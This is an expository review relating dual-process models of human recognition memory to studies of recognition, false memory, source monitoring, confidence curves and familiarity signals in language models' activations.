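The some-or-none model fitted both materials well. The probability of recollection was similar for words (0.47) and photographs (0.44), but the average boost was larger for photographs (2.48 standard deviations) than for words (1.84). An extra parameter should improve a model's fit, but this model also fitted better than a three-parameter combination of its two rivals, so flexibility alone doesn't explain its success.

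The second experiment also asked people about the source of each item. People could identify the source of old items they had rated with high confidence. For many other old items, they had no idea of the source but could still tell them from new items better than chance. This is what should happen if recollection fails completely for some items and leaves only familiarity. The simplest extension of Wixted's account to source memory oddly predicts that people will tend to choose the wrong source for old items with very low ratings. Other researchers found that this extension fitted the data poorly and proposed adjustments.

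Kellen and Klauer tested for complete failure differently, using only studied words that people did not recognise. If people remember nothing about these words, they should reject them with the same confidence however well they studied them. If memory is graded, a missed word should still seem slightly more familiar after better study. The University of Basel reports that the results favoured complete failure. This is evidence against a purely graded signal, but it doesn't directly support Yonelinas's model, in which words that people fail to recollect still have graded familiarity.

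A good fit also doesn't show that the parameter R measures recollection. DeCarlo had already proposed an equation for old-or-new tests that is mathematically identical to the some-or-none model. He suggested that people pay attention to some items during study and not to others, which also produces two groups of old items. Onyper and colleagues accept that they can't use the curve to choose between these explanations, so they turned to source memory.

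The unequal-variance equation is just as ambiguous. In *Forgetting tracked by recognition of pictures*, Laming (2021) showed 33 students 1,000 colour slides and tested them ten times over about four months. He fitted unequal-variance curves to their ratings but interprets them as evidence that retrieval either succeeds or fails. He argues that people rate each picture relative to the previous one. Recognising a picture therefore raises the rating above the previous one, but not always as far as "definitely old". This spreads the recognised pictures over several confidence levels and bends the curve.

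### Changing one process and sparing the other

Because several explanations can lead to the same equation, defenders of two processes also rely on dissociations, in which a change to the task or the brain affects one process but not the other. For example, Norris and Yonelinas argue that standard single-signal models need additional assumptions to explain why the z-ROC slope was below 1 for repeated colours and above 1 for changed ones. The unequal-variance model could fit both slopes by reversing which items vary more, but that reversal would need an explanation.

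One dissociation is not enough to show that there are two processes. In Yonelinas's 1994 experiments, shorter lists raised recollection and hardly changed familiarity. A single underlying memory strength could produce this result if it determined both estimates and the familiarity estimate leveled off while the recollection estimate was still rising. Any improvement to an already good memory would then appear mostly as recollection. To rule this out, researchers need two manipulations with the same starting point, one with a larger effect on recollection and the other with a larger effect on familiarity.

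Pratte and Rouder ran such a test with 52 students, who each studied 240 words. For half the words, they typed a related word, which should mainly help recollection. For the other half, they only counted the vowels. The words appeared in red lower case or green upper case, and half of them switched colour and case before the test. Keeping a word's appearance the same should mainly help familiarity. The students then rated the 240 old words and 240 new ones on a six-point scale.

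A conventional analysis seemed to favour two processes. Typing a related word instead of counting vowels raised recollection from 0.16 to 0.50 and familiarity (d′) from 0.90 to 1.42. Keeping the appearance the same raised familiarity from 1.07 to 1.24 but barely changed recollection (0.34 compared with 0.32). Many researchers would have reported that appearance affects only familiarity.

But this analysis averaged over words, and it treated the lack of a significant effect on recollection as evidence of no effect. Pratte and Rouder therefore refitted the dual-process model to allow for differences between people and between words. They then plotted each manipulation's effect on recollection against its effect on familiarity and drew a line between the two points. The line slopes downwards if each manipulation affects its own process more than the other manipulation does. In all 5,000 samples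 they drew from the fitted model, it sloped upwards, because typing a related word had the larger effect on both processes.

Two more experiments gave the same result. Both required people to answer between half a second and a second after the word appeared, and one also cut the study list to 80 words. For words whose vowels people had counted, the deadline mainly reduced familiarity, although it should have reduced recollection most because recollection is slower. Across the 12 conditions of the three experiments, the estimates of recollection and familiarity tended to rise together, roughly along a single curve.

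One comparison was consistent with the dual-process model, in that shortening the list did mainly raise recollection. Pratte and Rouder distrust this result because about a third of the people in the two speeded experiments gave almost only extreme ratings. Their answers give only one useful point on the ROC curve, and any mixture of recollection and familiarity can fit a single point.

I would be wary of reading too much into these failures, a careful critic might add, because the manipulation of appearance was so weak.

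It raised familiarity by 0.17, a third of the 0.52 that came from typing a related word, so the line was likely to slope upwards whether or not there is a second process. Pratte and Rouder acknowledge that the effect was small, but reply that decades of research have not produced any manipulation with a large effect on familiarity alone, once researchers allow for changes in people's criteria.

A change in people's criteria can look like a second memory process. In earlier remember/know experiments, deeper study mostly changed the number of "remember" answers, while a match between study and test mostly changed the number of "know" answers. Pratte and Rouder show that a single memory signal can reproduce this pattern almost exactly if the match mainly shifts where people place their criteria. The experiments did reveal two separate factors, but one of them may have been a decision process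 rather than a kind of memory.

Brain damage can have larger effects than a change of colour. *Hemispheric Lateralization Interrupted* describes work by Bowles and colleagues on people who had surgery for temporal lobe epilepsy. Patients who had the standard operation lost recollection but kept familiarity. Patient NB, who had only perirhinal and entorhinal tissue removed, lost familiarity but kept recollection. *Effect of frontal lobe lesions on the recollection and familiarity components* also reports reduced familiarity and intact recollection, but the patients with frontal lesions accepted more new items as old, perhaps because they had trouble telling similar items apart.

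Opposite losses in different patients are probably the best evidence for two processes. If recognition depended on a single memory strength, weakening it should never lower only familiarity in one patient and only recollection in another. But NB is one person, and Pratte and Rouder point out that nobody had checked the patient studies with statistics as strict as their own. When other researchers applied a similar analysis to brain-wave recordings that seemed to separate the two processes, a single dimension was enough to explain the variation.

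### More than two routes

There may also be more than two processes. *There is more to memory than recollection and familiarity* argues that people also know and infer the past. In one of Kihlstrom's experiments, people who studied the words more were more likely to say they simply knew a word had been on the list, while reports of merely feeling that it had been there fell to zero. The usual remember/know test would count both as "know", even though they changed in opposite directions.

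Kihlstrom also describes an example of inference. Depressed patients studied a list of words just before electroconvulsive therapy, which left them with severe amnesia for the list. They recognised few of the words when they had to be fairly sure. When the researchers told them to accept any word that seemed at all familiar, they did much better without making more false alarms. The patients seem to have used feelings of familiarity to infer which words they had studied. A model with two memory parameters, R and d′, has to divide knowing and inferring between them, whatever processes actually produced the responses.

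A lopsided ROC curve is therefore poor evidence of two processes in any new setting, including a language model whose confidence scores give a z-ROC slope below 1. Researchers need an intervention that impairs one process and spares the other, and preferably a second with the reverse effect. They also have to check that neither intervention merely shifted the criterion. Psychologists depend on rare patients such as NB for much of this evidence, but researchers can alter a language model's activations and repeat the test as often as they like.

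## What do recognition tests and confidence curves show in language models?

Researchers can give language models the same recognition tests that psychologists give to people, but the results depend on whether the studied material is in the model's weights or in its prompt. What a model learned in training about Astrid Lindgren's birthplace is stored in its weights. Material in the prompt does not change the weights and stays available while the model answers, as in an open-book test. Recalled and familiarity-driven answers about Lindgren both draw on the weights, so tests of material learned in training are more directly relevant to them, but many recent experiments put the studied material in the prompt instead.

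### Sentences in the weights

Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained 19 models on 600 sentences and tested whether they could distinguish these from new ones. The models were small by current standards, with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. The sentences came from blog posts published between April and October 2022, too recent to be in the models' original training data. Each model trained on them one, two or three times.

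In each trial, Orhan compared the model's loss on a studied sentence with its loss on a new one. Loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each word that comes next. Orhan treated lower loss as a sign of greater familiarity, and so counted a trial as correct if the studied sentence had the lower loss.

After a single exposure, almost all the models were highly accurate. They easily exceeded the human accuracy that Orhan estimated from a 1967 experiment by Shepard, which used shorter and simpler sentences. Accuracy stayed very high when the new sentence paraphrased the studied one or differed from it by a single word, such as "duty" in place of "obligation".

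Recall was harder than recognition. Orhan tested it by giving the models the first half of each sentence and checking whether they completed it. No model came close to perfect recall after one exposure, but most did after three, at least for ordinary sentences. When Orhan then trained one model, GPT-J-6B, on news articles, its recall of the original sentences dropped sharply within about ten weight updates, while its recognition of them declined much less.

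This resembles familiarity outlasting recollection, but a single graded memory could produce the same result. A model can recognise a sentence if its loss on it is even slightly lower than on the alternative, but can recall it only if the right word is the most probable one at every step. If further training gradually weakens the memory, recall will fail first.

Loss is also an imperfect measure of familiarity. A model that gives a higher probability to "obligation" than to "duty" has retained a specific detail of the sentence, whereas familiarity in people involves no retrieval of detail. Loss also depends on how ordinary a text is. Models usually predict normal sentences better than strings of random words, but one exposure to the random strings reversed this, partly because it made the model worse at predicting normal ones.

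Orhan chose the studied and new sentences at random from the same blogs, so differences in how ordinary the sentences are should average out in the main experiment. They can't average out for a single question from a user, where a low loss may mean that the model was trained on the question or only that its wording is common.

### Facts in the prompt

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, measured a graded signal for old and new items. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, a list of statements that placed made-up objects in made-up locations, then asked about one pairing at a time. Half the pairings were on the list. The rest recombined its objects and locations, so that both parts were familiar and only the combination was new. From the probabilities of the model's possible replies, Cao and colleagues calculated an evidence score:

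a = log [P(old) / P(new)]

A positive score favours "old", a negative one favours "new", and zero is the criterion.

Cao and colleagues asked 9,800 questions, varying the number of statements in which each object and location appeared (its "fan"). As the fan rose from 1 to 20, the hit rate for studied pairs stayed between about 97% and 99%, but the false-alarm rate for recombined pairs rose from 17% to 53%. The average score for recombined pairs rose from about −4.7 to 0.

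Cao and colleagues suggest that familiarity-like evidence accumulates. The more often an object and a location occur in the list, the more closely a new combination of them resembles the list as a whole. Errors rise similarly in people. In a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross, false alarms rose from 9% to 22% as the fan went from 1 to 4, while hits did not consistently fall.

Some of the change looks like a shift towards answering "old". The average score for studied pairs also rose, from about 6.6 to 8.3. Under the equal-variance equations, the hit and false-alarm rates give a drop in d′ from about 2.8 to 2.2 and in the criterion from about −0.5 to −1.2. The model therefore became somewhat worse at telling studied pairs from unstudied ones, and more likely to call either kind "old".

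Retrieval could also explain the rise in false alarms. A model that retrieves an object's location can reject every other location if the object has only one, but retrieving one of 20 locations rules out nothing. False alarms could therefore rise because retrieval is less useful for rejecting new pairs, even if familiarity hasn't changed. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Cao and colleagues used z-ROC curves to allow for unequal spread, but they did not fit the dual-process model.

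### Words that were never on the list

The Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) task is a standard way to produce false memories in people. People study a list such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", which omits the obvious associate, "sleep". Many later say that this missing word, known as the lure, was on the list. In the human study that *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) uses as its baseline, people accepted lures 70% of the time.

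Complete language models are much less susceptible. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* put 12 lists in the prompt and found that larger models did not make human-like errors. In a similar test by Cao and colleagues, GPT-4.1 accepted 11% of lures and 5% of other unstudied words, and two smaller models rejected every lure. These results are unsurprising because the models could consult the list.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, studied hybrid models, which carry earlier text forward in two forms. Attention layers keep a separate entry for every earlier token, which the model can look up later. Recurrent layers compress everything into a fixed-size summary. Afendulev and colleagues let a model read a text, then erased either the attention entries or the recurrent summary before it read the question.

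With only its attention entries, Qwen3.5-4B found 89% of the values in a small dictionary but followed an instruction to answer in a particular language only 1% of the time. With only its recurrent summary, it found none of the values but followed the language instruction 70% of the time.

Afendulev and colleagues then gave the models DRM lists and asked whether an exact word had appeared. The complete models accepted at least 97% of the studied words and none of the lures. The table gives the proportion of "yes" answers when only one part remained.

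| Model | Part kept | Studied words | Lures | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Recurrent | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Attention | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Recurrent | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Attention | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | Recurrent | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | Attention | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | Recurrent | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
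| Falcon-H1-7B | Attention | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

With the recurrent summary alone, the models wrongly accepted 45% to 99% of the lures. They rejected most unrelated words, so they were not answering "yes" to everything. The summary seems to preserve the general subject of the list but not which words were on it. Falcon-H1-7B's results are harder to interpret, because with attention alone it accepted more than half of the unrelated words.

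The summary also seems to keep parts of words. After a list that included "sunflower" and "moonlight", models running on the summary sometimes accepted "sunlight". Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of such recombinations, compared with 18% when only the first part had appeared and 5% when only the second had. But it accepted only 53% of the compounds that were on the list, so its memory for this material was generally poor.

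### Is this the dissociation that memory researchers want?

The experiments on hybrid models come closer than the others to a double dissociation between recollection and familiarity, because the researchers intervened on separate parts of the system. A model left with only its recurrent summary resembles a patient who has lost recollection but still finds words familiar. The opposite case would require showing that removing the summary impairs familiarity and spares recollection.

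The evidence for that opposite case is weak. Keeping only attention reduced acceptance of studied words in three of the four models. In Qwen3.5-4B, for example, it fell from 97% to 71%. This could reflect a loss of familiarity or a stricter criterion, since the model accepted no lures or unrelated words. Afendulev and colleagues recorded yes-or-no answers without confidence ratings, so there is no ROC curve to help distinguish these explanations. The clear double dissociation in their study is between looking up items and controlling the language or style of the reply, which they compare to the distinction between explicit and implicit memory.

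A single graded similarity score can also lead to accepting lures, without a separate familiarity process. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) represented the words of 24 DRM lists as vectors and measured how similar each lure was to the studied words. A similarity threshold strict enough to reject every unrelated word still accepted 58% of the lures, close to the human rate of about 55%.

Erasing half of a model's memory also puts it in a state that never occurred in training, which may cause some of its errors. To address this, Afendulev and colleagues combined the attention entries from one text with the recurrent summary from another. In three of the four models, at least 99% of answers had the dictionary value from the first text and the language from the second. In Falcon-H1-7B, 87% to 89% did. They did not try this with the DRM lists. A useful test would combine attention entries from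 an unrelated list with a summary of the "sleep" list and check whether the model accepts "sleep".

The pattern may not hold in larger models. In a single run, Qwen3.5-27B accepted 29% of lures with either part alone. The results also concern text in the prompt. Ordinary transformer models rely on attention throughout, so they have no recurrent summary to isolate.

### Who supplied the word?

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a test of source memory for six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In each pair of words, either the user supplied the second word or the model had to invent it. The researchers then asked the model to say who had produced the second word and to rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

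The models identified their own words perfectly when asked straight away. In a second experiment, they went through a block of 10 or 20 pairs before any questions, and accuracy fell to 48% for their own words and 66% for the user's. The gap was wider in the runs without feedback on their answers, at 38% and 76%. Most of the models had a d′ near zero in these runs, so they mainly favoured the answer "the user" and could not tell the sources apart. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which had a d′ of about 2 in the 10-pair block.

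Copying errors don't explain the whole decline. Some models had miscopied the user's word, which would make it harder to identify later, but without feedback, accuracy on the user's words was still only 79% when the models had copied them correctly.

In the second experiment, confidence did not predict whether an individual answer was correct once Ranjan and colleagues accounted for the model and the conditions. With feedback and the shorter block, Llama 3.3 70B got better at identifying sources, but the AUROC of its confidence ratings was 0.34, meaning it tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

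These failures can't show whether the models had familiarity without recollection. To test that, the researchers would also have had to ask the models whether each word was old or new, as Onyper and colleagues did with people. A model that recognised the words but could not identify their source would match the human pattern more closely.

### Curves for right and wrong answers

A confidence score for answers to ordinary questions can also produce an ROC curve. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, scored models' answers to trivia questions by the average log-probability of their tokens:

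confidence = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token. The hit rate is the proportion of correct answers that score above a threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of incorrect answers that do.

Cacioli had first applied this method to two versions of Llama 3 8B and to Mistral 7B. Each model answered 8,000 questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words. The z-ROC slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, which overlaps with the typical human range of 0.6 to 0.9.

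These slopes are not evidence of recollection. Cacioli's curve compares correct answers with incorrect ones, rather than old items with new ones, and the questions have no study event for the model to recollect. The correct answers may also come from all three routes, since a guess based on a name can be right. A slope below 1 shows only that confidence varied more among correct answers than among incorrect ones. Cacioli's explanation is that models know some answers well and others barely, while their wrong answers tend to have middling probabilities.

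Even the slopes are unstable. The later analysis added a fourth model, Gemma 2 9B, and grouped the confidence scores differently. It also corrected an automatic marking program that had often rejected right answers in long sentences. Of the answers that people judged correct, the program had rejected 53% from one model and 26% from another. The table compares the slopes at a temperature of 1 on TriviaQA, the larger of the two question sets.

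| Model | Slope, first analysis | Slope, later analysis | AUROC, later analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 0.78 | 1.18 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | not tested | 1.01 | 0.76 |

The slope for the base version of Llama moved from below 1 to above 1. Correcting the marking changed the slopes by less than 0.05 on these questions, so most of the difference probably comes from how Cacioli grouped the scores. Anyone who had taken the original slopes as a sign of recollection would have had to withdraw that claim for this model because of how the data were analyzed.

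### Temperature and fluent errors

Psychologists can shift people's criterion alone by changing the rewards for each answer, because the studied words stay the same. Cacioli's first analysis found that changing the temperature doesn't do the same for language models, because it changes the answer as well as the confidence. For the base version of Llama, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2 increased the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.86, even though the model got fewer questions right. This is probably because high temperatures produce some unlikely wrong answers that are easy to separate from correct ones.

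The later analysis limits this finding. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, how informative confidence was about correctness changed substantially only for that base model and stayed nearly constant for the other three.

Instructions didn't cleanly shift the criterion either. When Cacioli told the models to be cautious, the two instruction-tuned models refused 8% to 11% of questions, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. By contrast, *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) found that GPT-5 and two other recent models did shift their criterion when a prompt described one answer as risky. Those models only had to choose between two answers, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative, so the difference in results may come from the tasks, the models or both.

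Another test in the first analysis bears more directly on familiarity-driven answers. Cacioli calculated the probability each model gave to correct answers from the question sets. In most conditions, these answers scored lower than the model's own wrong answers, and the two groups were barely separable. But when Cacioli used random wrong answers instead, the groups were 1.7 to 3.4 standard deviations apart.

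The probabilities therefore contain information about correctness, but the fluency of a model's own errors obscures it. Those errors consist of words the model rated as likely, whereas the correct answers came from elsewhere and were not always worded as the model would have worded them. A high probability can reflect either the correctness of the answer or wording that the model tends to produce. Familiarity-driven errors should be especially hard to detect from these probabilities, although a false fact stored in the model could be just as fluent.

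### Why not use meta-d′?

Psychologists often use a statistic called meta-d′ to measure how well confidence tracks accuracy. In a task with two possible answers, meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce a person's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 when the ratings use all the information available for the decision.

Servajean and Servajean recommend this measure for language models over AUROC, because a model that is better at the task will usually have a higher AUROC for its confidence, even if it uses the available information no better. In their three two-choice tasks, every model had an M-ratio below 1.

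An earlier version of the later paper also used the M-ratio, but Cacioli now argues that it doesn't suit open questions, because a question like "Where was Astrid Lindgren born?" has no pair of alternatives from which to calculate d′. A researcher could treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the alternatives, but d′ and meta-d′ would then come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so the M-ratio would be close to 1 by construction. In Cacioli's data, the resulting ratios ranked the models almost exactly as their z-ROC slopes did, with a correlation of 0.95, so they mainly reflected unequal spread. Servajean and Servajean also recommend meta-d′ only for two-choice tasks, so the disagreement between the papers is smaller than it might seem.

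Cacioli instead measures how much confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is correct:

information ratio = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before we see the confidence score, and I is how much of that uncertainty the score removes. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right, which gives an H of 0.97 bits. If 80% of the answers in its more confident half are right and 40% in the other half are, confidence removes about 0.125 bits, so the ratio of I to H is 13%. The measured ratios on TriviaQA ranged from 15% for Gemma to 30% for the base version of Llama. All four models had their lowest ratio on science and technology questions.

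These differences matter if someone accepts only the more confident half of a model's answers. Doing so raised accuracy from 48% to 74% for the base version of Llama, and from 63% to 80% for Gemma. The ratio ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC, so AUROC, the simpler measure, would have been enough for this purpose. An earlier claim that less accurate models have more informative confidence lost most of its support once Cacioli corrected the marking. Some marking errors remain, so small differences between models may not be reliable.

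### What nobody seems to have fitted

No known study fits the dual-process model to a language model's activations. *Evoking User Memory* (2026) borrows the terms "familiarity" and "recollection" for a system that searches stored notes about a user. When the notes are similar enough to a question, the system takes the closest matches, which the paper calls familiarity. The similarity scores compare the question with the notes, so they don't measure whether the model that writes the answer has seen the question before.

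Orhan's method would allow a proper fit, because the researcher controls which sentences are old. The researcher could train a model on half of a set of sentences, read a graded score for every sentence from the activations, and estimate R and d′ from the resulting curve. Several explanations would probably fit that curve, as they do with curves from people, so the researcher would still have to remove different parts of the activations and look for opposite dissociations.

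## Does a language model register that a name is familiar?

Language models carry a signal that a name is familiar, and researchers can read it from the activations before the model starts its answer. Strengthening or weakening the signal can turn a refusal into an invented fact, or an answer into a refusal. The signal is much less useful for predicting whether an answer will be correct.

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, found early evidence that models register whether a name is familiar. They gave models the words "This document describes" followed by a name, and read the activations at the end of the name, about three-quarters of the way through the layers. A probe called KEEN used these activations to predict what share of questions about that subject the model would answer correctly. Its predictions for new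 names correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 in six models, compared with 0.32 or less for the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

KEEN gives each name a single score, so it can't show which fact is missing. It might estimate that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly without showing that the model can't name his military academy. Gottesman and Geva also trained the probe to predict accuracy, so its score may reflect stored facts as much as familiarity.

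### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to familiar names of any kind. They asked Google's open Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the rest.

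For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues calculated how often it was active at the last token of known names, then subtracted how often it was active for unknown ones. A feature active for 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name, which ruled out any that worked only for, say, basketball players.

The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. One responded to "LeBron James", "Yellow Submarine" and "12 Angry Men", and another to the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented titles "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men". For 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features were more active and the known-name features were less active.

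Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2, which Google had trained to decline some questions it lacked the information to answer. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter model, it refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown.

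The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had no chat training. Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour, declining to answer.

The familiarity signal also affects recall. Some attention heads in later layers carry facts from a name to the end of the question, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names. Steering is therefore less useful for separating the two processes, because changing the familiarity signal may also disrupt recall.

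Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model correctly recalled facts about it, so the features they found may detect retrievable facts rather than familiarity alone. The steering was also strong, at about twice the normal size of the activations, and its effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024. They replaced part of the model with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and mapped how these features influenced one another for a given prompt. They then checked the map by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

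When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model outputs an apology and a statement that it can't find a record of him. Without the chat format, the same model completes a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball". In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears, increase the activity of the "can't answer" features.

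A question about Michael Jordan activates features specific to him, which in turn activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "basketball". On this account, the model declines to answer unless features that signal familiarity suppress that response. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, and the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

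Contrary to expectation, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be large compared with the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

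### A familiar name and a missing fact

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their team, it declined to answer.

Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. They suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model could not supply a correct title. When Lindsey and colleagues weakened the known-answer and known-entity features enough, the model declined this question too.

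This is the closest known counterpart in a language model to Mandler's passenger on the bus, because the name is familiar but the required detail is missing. The passenger, however, realises he can't place the man and keeps searching his memory, while the model goes straight to an answer. In this way it is more like the people in Reder and Ritter's experiments, who chose to retrieve an answer because the numbers in the problem looked familiar.

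The model had some relevant information, since a deep learning paper is a plausible guess for a deep learning researcher. Familiarity with the name probably allowed the model to answer, and what it had learned about Karpathy's field shaped the answer. One example can't show how often this happens.

### Recognising athletes without getting the facts right

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and accuracy for the same names in four models from the Polish Bielik family. The names covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 well-known, 42 obscure but real and 42 invented names of each type. Each of the 504 prompts asked for one sentence saying who or what the name referred to. Brzezinka recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the answer began.

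Besides training a probe, Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity was within a layer, which requires no labelled examples. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations of the layer's units, each unit's share of the activity is:

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + …)

concentration = p₁² + p₂² + …

If four units are equally active, each has a 0.25 share of the activity and the concentration is 0.25. If one unit has all the activity, the concentration is 1. Brzezinka expected activity to be concentrated for known names and spread out for unknown ones, and used entropy as a second measure of the spread.

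The table shows how well these measures separated well-known athletes from invented ones, and how often the models described the well-known athletes correctly. An athlete counts as correctly described only if a language-model judge accepted all five of the answers that Brzezinka sampled.

| Bielik model | AUROC, better spread measure | AUROC, probe | Correct of 42, strict judge | Correct of 42, lenient judge |
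|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 0.99 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 1.00 | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model's activations separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the strict judge found that it did not reliably describe any of the 42 famous athletes correctly. Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The strict judge also rejected some answers only because the length limit had cut them off, so the score of zero makes the model look worse than it was. The lenient judge allowed for cut-off answers and still found a rise from 6 athletes to 33.

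Picking the best layer after seeing the results inflates the AUROC. To measure this, Brzezinka shuffled the labels thousands of times and repeated the whole procedure. The AUROC stayed below about 0.74 in 95% of the shuffles, well short of the real results. The other types of name gave similar results, and a probe trained on one group of people, such as writers, worked almost perfectly on the others. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for a signal of whether a model will recall a fact. The signal requires a minimum model size, but it appears early in training and does not strengthen in proportion to size.

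Brzezinka concludes that familiarity and reliability can't both reflect the same quantity. However, a single graded memory could produce these results, as in Orhan's experiment, if recognising a celebrity takes only a weak memory and describing one correctly takes a strong one. Brzezinka accepts that telling famous names from invented ones is too easy a test to show whether familiarity itself improves with model size.

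A more direct test is to use the activations to separate the famous athletes whom a model describes correctly from those it gets wrong. In the eight comparisons with enough athletes in each group, the spread measures had AUROCs of only 0.68 to 0.78, and those scores could largely reflect the choice of the best layer. Probes trained for this task ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, with no consistent pattern. The 0.93 came from the largest model, but it is based on only nine athletes with wrong answers.

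Consistency across the five sampled answers predicted correctness better, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. But Brzezinka calculated these AUROCs over all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, which probably made the test easier.

The Bielik models hardly ever acted on the signal. They refused in 2 of 2,520 answers about athletes, although two-thirds of the questions concerned obscure or invented people. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have made refusals less likely. But with the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B, a newer Google model, refused all five times for 28 of the obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. A familiarity signal therefore does not produce refusals by itself, and a model probably has to learn to refuse in later training.

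A model's explicit judgement of what it can answer may also fail to reflect what it has newly learned. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked seven models whether they could answer each question correctly, then trained them on new facts. Accuracy rose in all seven models, but the judgements became less informative in six. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while the AUROC of its judgements fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to chance.

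This judgement seems to form later than the familiarity signal. Brzezinka's probes could detect familiarity from about one-fifth of the way through a model's layers. Fu and colleagues disrupted the activations for a name, restored them one layer at a time, and found that the judgement recovered most at about two-thirds of the model's depth. Earlier work had placed factual associations at about one-third. These depths come from different models and methods, so they only suggest this order.

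### Twelve models and 1,440 names

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) replaced the easy contrast with names across the whole range of fame. The new set had 300 real names and 60 invented ones for each of the same four types. Brzezinka divided the real names into ten equal groups by their Polish Wikipedia page views over a year.

The twelve models came from Bielik, PLLuM, Gemma-4 and Qwen3. The PLLuM models are non-Polish models trained further on Polish text, while Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are multilingual. Brzezinka trained a probe on each model to separate the three most popular groups of names from the invented names, then checked how closely the probe's score tracked popularity among all the real names.

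| Family | Correlation with popularity, all models | AUROC for real and invented names, largest model | Answers refused, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 0.35 to 0.57 | 0.93 | 0 of 1,600 |
| PLLuM | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.90 | 0 of 1,600 |
| Gemma-4 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 779 of 1,600 |
| Qwen3 | about 0 to 0.11 | 0.86 | 0 of 1,600 |

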